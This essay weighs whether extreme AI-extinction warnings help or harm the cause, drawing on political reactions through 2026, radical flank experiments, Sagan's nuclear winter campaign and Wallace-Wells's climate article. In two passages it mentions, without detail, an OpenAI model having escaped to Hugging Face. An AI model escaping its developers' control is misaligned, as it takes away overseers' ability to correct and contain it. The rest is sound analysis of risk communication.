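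Defenders can fairly say that Yudkowsky got a forecast of human extinction into a White House briefing within a day. But the milder letter had come up a minute earlier in the same briefing, and nobody laughed at it. Jean-Pierre gave substantially the same answer both times. Neither she nor Doocy mentioned airstrikes, so people were laughing at the prediction or at the way Doocy delivered it.

Two months later the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and after that it was hard to call the idea fringe. The TIME article may have helped by making such a statement look restrained. The signatories may also have been responding to other events, such as GPT-4 and Hinton's departure from Google at the start of May. Within a month, Nature's editors called such warnings fearmongering, so even a statement with Hinton's name on it did not make the subject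 respectable to everyone in science.

In 2025, politicians could discuss the danger but were doing little about it. When an interviewer asked Vance whether the American government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. He treated it as a real question, which Jean-Pierre had not done. But Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, described AI safety campaigners as facing political adversity, with few recent policy wins. Two and a half years after the TIME article, the demand for drastic measures had not made modest ones easy to pass.

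### The Coxon post

In September 2026, Coxon resigned and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Lichtenberg compares it with two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

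Politicians reacted quickly, with Cruz calling the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours. On a podcast in January 2025, he had asked Elon Musk how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was, and Soares thought that conversation was a bit dismissive overall. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development.

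These proposals are the defenders' best evidence, because a ban and a treaty are close to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2023, when hardly any politician would have repeated it. He and Soares spent the years in between explaining the idea to as many people as they could. But a ban is a fairly obvious response to a technology that might kill everyone, and a senator could think of it without reading either of them.

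The warning that spread furthest was candid but not extreme. Neither Coxon nor Hubinger, whose support made it "vastly more explosive" according to Axios, claimed near-certainty or became known for demanding military force. The warning's reach is much better evidence for Soares's advice to speak plainly than for Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent.

People were suspicious of Hubinger's post too, despite its candour. Many took it for a blunder or for fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Critics who think companies' mild warnings are insincere can evidently think the same of frank ones.

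### What else could have moved the window?

Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had already said most of what Coxon said, and suggests that the audience had changed. When Hinton left Google in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue. Polls first showed majorities against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity bills. People who already disliked the industry were more willing to believe the worst about it. Opposition was well established when Coxon posted his warning, whereas opinion was only starting to turn when Sharma posted his.

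By the time Coxon posted, the OpenAI model had also escaped to Hugging Face and employees of the AI companies had signed their statement on pacing. Yudkowsky had no such events to support his case in March 2023. His warnings may still have made people who heard them quicker to see an escaped model as a sign of something worse. But the warnings had been public for years, and most of the shift in the Overton window came after the incidents.

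A third explanation has little to do with whether the danger is real. Lichtenberg describes research on cascades, in which people adopt a belief because others appear to hold it. Suppose each person has a private hunch about whether the danger is real, and that hunches are right 60 per cent of the time. People speak in turn, and each hears everyone before them. If the first two both say that the danger is real, a third person whose own hunch says the opposite should still put the odds in its favour at

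(0.6/0.4) × (0.6/0.4) × (0.4/0.6) = 1.5.

So she agrees with them, and so does everyone after her, whatever they privately think. The whole crowd then reflects the judgement of two people, and the chance that both are wrong is

0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 31 per cent.

Ridicule can spread the same way. If the first two reporters in a press room laugh, the others have some reason to laugh too. On this account, the mood can change suddenly without much new evidence, and a hundred million views do not show that a hundred million people have been persuaded. The views also do not show that Coxon is wrong, since a cascade can spread a true belief as easily as a false one.

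Yudkowsky might deserve some indirect credit. Collier calls him the founder of AI safety as a field and thinks most people in it probably chose the work because of him in some way. If so, some of the insiders whose warnings alarmed politicians in 2026 might not have entered the field without him. But he set out the basic argument mostly in essays from 2005 to 2008, long before he wrote about airstrikes. Those essays already treated extinction as the default outcome of building superintelligence, so a very pessimistic claim did attract some people, mainly those willing to read many long blog posts. That doesn't show that TIME's readers responded the same way.

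The message also seems to work differently on politicians and the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that three people at the campaign group ControlAI used the message to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, but argues that it is the wrong one for building public pressure. Engagious found in tests in the summer of 2026 that the most effective script for ordinary Americans began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then turned to the escaped model, and raised catastrophe only at the end.

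### Radicals and moderates

Another version of the defence, which is easier to test, is that Yudkowsky's demands may make those of Hinton or the Center for AI Safety look reasonable. Researchers who study protest use the term "radical flank effect" for any effect, good or bad, that a movement's radicals have on support for its moderates. Someone who wants safety tests may seem sensible beside someone who wants airstrikes, but people may also decide that anyone who worries about AI is like the person who wants airstrikes.

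Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and one on climate. Everyone read about two groups. The experimenters varied the first group's aims and tactics at random, while the second was always the same moderate group. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Average support for the moderate group, on a 100-point scale, was as follows:

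| | First group has moderate aims | First group has radical aims |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful tactics | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Violent tactics | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Violent tactics by the radical group raised support for the moderates by almost 4 points on average, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The effect was the same size in the animal rights experiment. Participants saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more, and they did not become less favourable to the wider cause. In the animal rights experiment, the radicals' tactics reduced their own support by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, about four times what the moderates gained.

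Radical aims had no reliable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. This is the more relevant result for AI, because Yudkowsky and Soares combine radical aims with peaceful tactics such as writing books, giving talks and drafting treaties. That puts them in the top right of the table, where support for the moderates was less than 2 points higher than in the top left, a difference that chance could easily produce. If people react to AI groups in the same way, the call for airstrikes has little effect on support for the moderates. It may still hurt the people who make it. In the animal rights experiment, radical aims lowered the first group's own support by 1.93 points, twice as much as radical tactics did.

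The distinction between tactics and aims does not fit perfectly. Some members of the violent animal rights group advocated violence against farmers, and the experimenters counted this as a tactic. Someone who hears only that Yudkowsky "wants to bomb data centres" may likewise think of him as violent. But Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more because they have actually happened, whereas any group can word its aims to suit itself. By that reasoning, proposing that governments use force is closer to an aim.

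### Evidence from real protests

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, London's orbital motorway. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent, according to *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) by the Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate protest.

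People weren't randomly assigned to hear about the motorway disruption, so other news could have contributed. The team's early account, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate*, attributes a simultaneous rise in support for climate policies to COP27, the United Nations climate conference held that month. The rise in support for Friends of the Earth is harder to explain this way, because it was associated with greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. But the disruption was again a tactic, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a group merely asks for something drastic.

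Other experiments give conflicting results on whether moderates gain at all. In *The Radical Flank* (2024), Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about environmental protests. Among 485 people in Britain, a violent group made the peaceful one more popular. Among 455 people asked about an American campaign against fracking, the main effect was a loss of support for the violent group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, an experiment with 8,001 people in France, found no gain for a moderate group. Extreme protests made people less willing to join the climate movement and less favourable to policies such as a carbon tax, and the more extreme the protest, the larger these losses. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain,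 in which extreme protests turned people against the activists but not against the cause.

The French experiment is the largest of these and the clearest evidence that radicals can damage a whole cause. The results may differ partly because of how people come across radicals and moderates. Simpson and colleagues admit that their participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which encourages comparison. With a longer gap, people might remember only that activists of this sort throw stones. The researchers also expect contamination when opponents persuade the public that radicals and moderates are one group, and more contrast when moderates publicly distance themselves from radicals.

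Both things have happened with AI. After the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, people in the industry blamed "doomers" in general. On another occasion, a threat allegedly made by an activist put OpenAI's San Francisco offices into lockdown. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that the campaign groups Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Nobody seems to have measured which had more influence on the public.

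### Would scientists react in the same way?

No one appears to have run a radical flank experiment on AI groups, with scientists or anyone else. The nearest result is from Soares's talk at Harvard, after which more of the audience strongly agreed with the mild statement of May 2023. But they had just heard an hour of argument about the danger and may have found it persuasive. To show a radical flank effect, a study would need to find the same shift among people who had heard of Soares's position but weren't convinced by it.

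There are good reasons not to apply the protest results to outside scientists. The experiments mostly measured whether people liked a group and would donate or turn up to support it. A physicist can think the Center for AI Safety is a reasonable organisation and still believe that AI will never threaten anyone. Dasch and colleagues also found, in their American study, that people who already sympathised with the cause reacted most strongly to the choice of tactics. Outside scientists who think AI risk is science fiction might hardly distinguish between the radicals and moderates who warn about it.

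Scientists may also judge the two groups by the basis for their estimates rather than by how radical they are. An estimate of 10 per cent looks modest next to 99.5 per cent, but the contrast doesn't persuade someone like Ball, who knew of Yudkowsky and Soares's warning and still thought Hubinger's lower figure had no basis.

A direct test would be simple to design. Half of a sample of scientists would read a short account of MIRI's proposals, the other half would read about an uncontroversial group, and all of them would then rate the same moderate AI safety organisation and give their own estimate of the risk. It would have to be large, though. To detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, the size that violent tactics produced in the American experiments, each half would need about

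2 × (2.8 / 0.14)² = 800 scientists.

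## How did scientists receive earlier doomsday warnings?

Scientists' reactions to two earlier warnings about the end of civilisation are on record. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan told the American public that smoke from a nuclear war could freeze the planet. In 2017 the journalist David Wallace-Wells warned that global warming could make much of the Earth uninhabitable. Many scientists objected to how these men presented the danger, but few seem to have concluded that there was no danger. Most were judging claims in or near their own fields, so their reactions are an imperfect guide to how a biologist responds to a warning about AI.

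### Sagan goes to the public first

A nuclear winter could follow if soot from burning cities rose above the rain clouds. Nothing would wash it out quickly there, so it would spread around the world and block sunlight for months or years. Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues, including Sagan, simulated this in *Nuclear winter* (1983) with models they had developed for volcanic eruptions. In many of their simulated wars, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures reached −15 to −25 °C. The researchers called their results "necessarily imprecise".

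Their paper came out in Science on 23 December 1983, but Sagan had announced the findings eight weeks earlier in Parade, a Sunday supplement. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, the supplement went to more than 10 million Americans, and the cover read, "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?" A conference in Washington followed the next day. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account, reports that the organisers had hired a public relations agency in April.

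Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, describes a five-day meeting in April of that year at which the team presented its findings in detail to almost 100 scientists. He also thanks many people for discussing or reviewing his article, including the physicist Edward Teller, who became his main opponent. Powell's accusation, in a master's thesis, that the team bypassed the normal channels of scientific review therefore seems too harsh. But most scientists were not at the meeting, and for eight weeks they had little more information than the press did.

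Sagan was less certain than Yudkowsky. He wrote that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims, and the strongest statement in the scientific papers was that human extinction "cannot be excluded". What he asked for was drastic, though. One of his scenarios was an attack on cities that used only 0.8 per cent of the explosive power in the strategic arsenals, which he put at about 13,000 megatons:

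0.008 × 13,000 ≈ 100 megatons.

Sagan said that if such a small war could wreck the climate, the superpowers would have to give up nearly all their weapons. He did not think the case for such deep cuts required certainty. He later compared the situation to Russian roulette, where someone about to pull the trigger has little reason to care whether one chamber is loaded or five.

### How scientists responded

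Some of the fiercest critics worked on nuclear weapons. Teller, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer" (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). Teller did not deny that the climate might cool, but said there were too many uncertainties to know. He also had a stake in the answer, because he was promoting a missile defence system that would be of little use if the winner's own country froze after the war. In 1983, an internal study by Livermore's own scientists found that a full-scale war could cool the continents by up to 30 °C. The study became public only recently, and Portside (2024) reprints an account of it.

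Politics does not explain all the criticism. Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, complained in *Nature* in 1986 about a lack of scientific integrity in nuclear winter research. Seitz (2016), in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, cites Emanuel with approval and mocks the 1983 model for treating the Earth as a dry ball with no continents or oceans.

The missing oceans mattered because seas lose heat slowly and keep nearby land warmer. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) used a more realistic model and found much milder cooling, which people soon called "nuclear autumn". They thought the original apocalyptic result was now very unlikely, but they still expected serious harm to agriculture. A three-year study by 300 scientists from more than 30 countries had already reported in 1985, and Malone argued in *Nuclear Winter*, a letter to The Scientist, that it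 had settled the scientific question. According to Ross, the large studies of the 1980s weakened the most extreme predictions of freezing but confirmed that a major war would be catastrophic for the climate.

Within three years, scientists had corrected Sagan's numbers and kept most of his mechanism. They could do this because his claim came with a model that sceptics could rerun after adding an ocean or changing the amount of smoke. Yudkowsky's argument has no such model. A physicist who doubts it can dispute the premises, but she can't revise one and calculate a less severe outcome. She is therefore more likely to have to accept or reject the whole argument, and the manner of the person making it may influence her more.

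### The Kuwait forecast

In January 1991, as Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan said on television that the effects would be very similar to those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which caused the "year without a summer". He said crop failures seemed "to be in the cards" for South Asia. According to Discover (1992), he based this on Turco's calculation that sunlight might heat the black smoke and lift it high into the atmosphere, where it could cool the Tibetan plateau enough to shut off the monsoon.

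The fires in Kuwait made the country itself far colder than usual, but the global disaster did not happen, and the monsoon came. Most of the smoke rose only about two miles, and none went above four. It was about half as dark as researchers had expected, so it absorbed less sunlight, and the soot mixed with water, which probably helped rain remove it. Firefighters had also put out all 650 fires by November, much sooner than people had feared.

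The fires were a much better test of Sagan's forecasting than of nuclear winter, since they produced less than 1 per cent of the smoke expected from a full-scale nuclear war. Discover reported that researchers would have to revise their figures for smoke but that the basic theory stood. Turco complained that on television the qualifications drop out and "you get saddled with one prediction". But milder forecasts were available at the time, and one of them, by Richard Small, proved closer to the truth. Sagan later admitted that he had been wrong. He had stated his prediction firmly and everyone could check it within a year, so it was the kind of mistake that listeners punished in the experiments on witnesses and advisers.

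It is difficult to say how much all this hurt Sagan. Smithsonian magazine describes heavy criticism, some of it from scientists who resented him for using his fame for advocacy. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences refused to elect him, although two years later it gave him a medal for public service. Harvard had denied him tenure in 1968, long before nuclear winter, so some colleagues' low opinion of him had other causes. Still, he was a Cornell professor with NASA medals who had edited a leading planetary science journal for 12 years. In the experiment with the sleep essay, credentials like these let an author make more extreme claims and still persuade readers. Sagan's credentials did not stop critics from focusing on him instead of his argument, and Yudkowsky has no comparable credentials.

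### Did the publicity delay acceptance?

Research continued after the Parade article. In late 1986 the US Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department burned 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles, and scientists flew aircraft through the smoke to measure it, according to Science Musings (1986). Congress held hearings and ordered the Defense Department to assess the theory. The department replied in 1985 that the possible climate effects only strengthened its existing policy of deterrence.

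Interest in nuclear winter did not collapse until the early 1990s. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) looked for the reasons in the scientific studies up to 2020 and selected policy papers. They mainly credit the end of the Cold War, but also blame the lack of practical policies, the difficulty of resolving the uncertainties, and a "problematic mixture of science and politics". The last of these, which they treat as a secondary cause, is the closest they come to judging Sagan's publicity.

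Sagan's forecast about Kuwait failed in 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December of that year, so an official who stopped reading about nuclear winter in 1992 could have been reacting to either event.

Researchers returned to the subject in 2007, calculating what a war between India and Pakistan would do, so the old quarrel had evidently not made it untouchable. But several of them had worked on nuclear winter in the 1980s, which makes the revival weaker evidence that the theory had won over new people. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of an October 2026 lecture at Stanford by Toon, one of the original authors, states that federal agencies have avoided building a research programme for 40 years. It contrasts thousands of papers on the extinction of the dinosaurs with tens on the consequences of nuclear war. Toon has an interest in more funding, and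 the burning forest shows that agencies did pay for some research. If they have neglected the subject, one possible reason is embarrassment over Sagan, and another is that the findings are unwelcome to people who plan for nuclear war.

The science of nuclear winter remains unsettled. University studies mostly predict severe cooling, while a 2018 study from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory found negligible effects from a regional war. Ross, who distrusts the weapons laboratories, attributes much of the split to institutional interests. The technical dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Nearly everyone agrees that a large amount there would cool the planet.

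In June 2025 the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report by a committee that Congress had requested. The committee found too many uncertainties at every stage, from how cities burn to how societies would cope. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, more than now exist, so the committee proposed scenarios of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single detonation. It wanted different teams to run their models on the same inputs and compare the results. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports newer simulations that still point towards danger, with strong cooling in the first several years after such a war. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

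After more than 40 years, Sagan's central claim has been neither refuted nor generally accepted. His publicity may have slowed efforts to settle it, but scientists would have lacked measurements of the smoke from a burning city even if he had publicized it less.

### "The Uninhabitable Earth"

Wallace-Wells's article, published in New York magazine in July 2017, warned that lethal heat, famine, plagues and permanent economic collapse could occur by the end of the century if people did not cut their emissions. It became the most widely read article in the magazine's history. Climate Feedback, a website where scientists assess press coverage, asked more than a dozen researchers to review it. They rated its scientific credibility as low, and most called it alarmist.

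Several scientists thought Wallace-Wells had exaggerated how fast thawing permafrost would release methane. He also wrote, incorrectly, that satellite data showed the planet warming more than twice as fast as scientists had thought. The magazine corrected that passage and published an annotated version of the article with his sources.

The climate scientist Michael Mann wrote that he was not a fan of such "doomist framing". He thought overstating the science makes the problem look unsolvable and leaves people feeling hopeless. But he did not want the subject played down either. According to Smithsonian magazine, he had written in an earlier book that attacks on climate scientists often led them to emphasise the best case.

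Mann feared that the article would backfire with the public. Unsurprisingly, neither he nor the reviewers suggested that it had made them doubt global warming. They had their own data and models, so they could blame the exaggeration on the journalist without doubting the science. A biologist who reads that AI will kill everyone has no estimate of her own that she trusts, so she is more likely than they were to treat an exaggeration as evidence about the whole field.

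Wallace-Wells later revised his outlook, writing in the New York Times Magazine in October 2022 that scientists now expected two to three degrees of warming this century, when only a few years earlier four or five had seemed likely. His reasons included cheap renewable energy, new policies and a growing view that the worst emissions scenarios had never been realistic. In giving that last reason, he admitted that his 2017 article had started from too dark a premise. The other two reasons are changes in the world that some campaigners would say alarm helped to bring about, though there is no way to test whether the article contributed.

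### Experiments on dire climate messages

Mann's worry about the public has some experimental support. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 Berkeley students a news article on global warming that ended with either dire consequences or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is basically fair became more sceptical about global warming after the dire ending. In a second experiment, with 45 people from around the United States, Feinberg and Willer first prompted some participants to think of the world as just. After watching frightening videos, those participants were more sceptical than the others and less willing to reduce their own emissions. Feinberg and Willer suggested that a catastrophe that harms innocent children contradicts the belief in a fair world, so people protect the belief by denying the catastrophe.

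The first experiment measured a real backfire, but on very few people. A far larger trial is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and a large international team published in 2024. They tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One of these was a doom-and-gloom text about the effects of climate change, intended to provoke negative emotions. The most effective intervention was different for each outcome:

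| Outcome | Most effective intervention | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making the threat feel closer | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information | The doom-and-gloom text | 12.1% |
| Doing a tedious task to have trees planted | None | None |

The doom-and-gloom text was by far the best at getting people to share the message, but it reduced the effort they put into planting trees. Effects were small overall and mostly limited to people who were not climate sceptics. These results suggest that a single article, whether stark or mild, may do little to convert dismissive scientists.

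With 12 groups, including the control group, each contained about 5,000 people, compared with about 48 in the Berkeley experiment. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so the newer estimates are about

√(5,000/48) ≈ 10

times as precise. Where the two disagree about the average effect of a dire message, the larger trial deserves more weight. It does not rule out a backfire among people who strongly believe in a just world. Both studied the general public, and neither tells us whether scientists respond in the same way.

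### Have warnings of technological doom always failed?

Some people dismiss AI risk without considering the argument, saying that every new technology has frightened somebody. The investor Sarah Guo has said that "everything from trains to electricity" was once considered the end of the world. This seems to be false. Victorian doctors worried that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear badly installed electric cables, but neither group predicted the end of the world.

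In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay published in Palladium in April 2026, Ben Landau-Taylor traces the first popular belief that technology would destroy civilisation to the years after the First World War, when politicians and writers expected ever more powerful weapons to do so. He finds no such popular belief during the Industrial Revolution. Some intellectuals worried in the 1860s that coal would run out, but the public took almost no notice.

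Landau-Taylor, a critic of the doomers, lists earlier warnings that he considers failures, about the new weapons of the 1930s, nuclear explosions and fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming. He says that careful thinkers first show that a disaster is possible, popularisers then announce that it is near, and the public loses interest after twenty or thirty years. He places Yudkowsky's warnings in this pattern, though he notes that Yudkowsky avoids giving dates.

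Several items on the list should not count as failures. Nuclear winter is a forecast of what would follow a large nuclear war, which has never happened. Landau-Taylor objects that the smoke from Kuwait did not rise as predicted and that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 dissipated too quickly. But the wildfire smoke did reach the stratosphere, the step sceptics doubt most. He also writes that pollution proved easy to solve, but he explains that governments solved it by making industry install equipment, and a warning that people act on will look mistaken afterwards.

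The clearest failure is the biologist Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s. Ehrlich later helped lead the campaign to warn of nuclear winter. Scientists who remembered his failed prediction had a fair reason to discount what he said in 1983, whatever his tone.

Even if all seven warnings count as failures, they are only weak evidence against moderate estimates of the risk. For the two forecasters who put the risk from each new technology at 10 per cent and 1 per cent, each survival favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.1, so seven favour it by about two to one. The same record is much stronger evidence against anyone who was nearly certain of each disaster.

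For physicists, the Large Hadron Collider is a better precedent. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the particle accelerator, near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists examined the possibility and agreed that there was no danger, and scientists in other fields could reasonably take their word for it. But AI researchers' median estimate of the equivalent risk from AI is 5 per cent.
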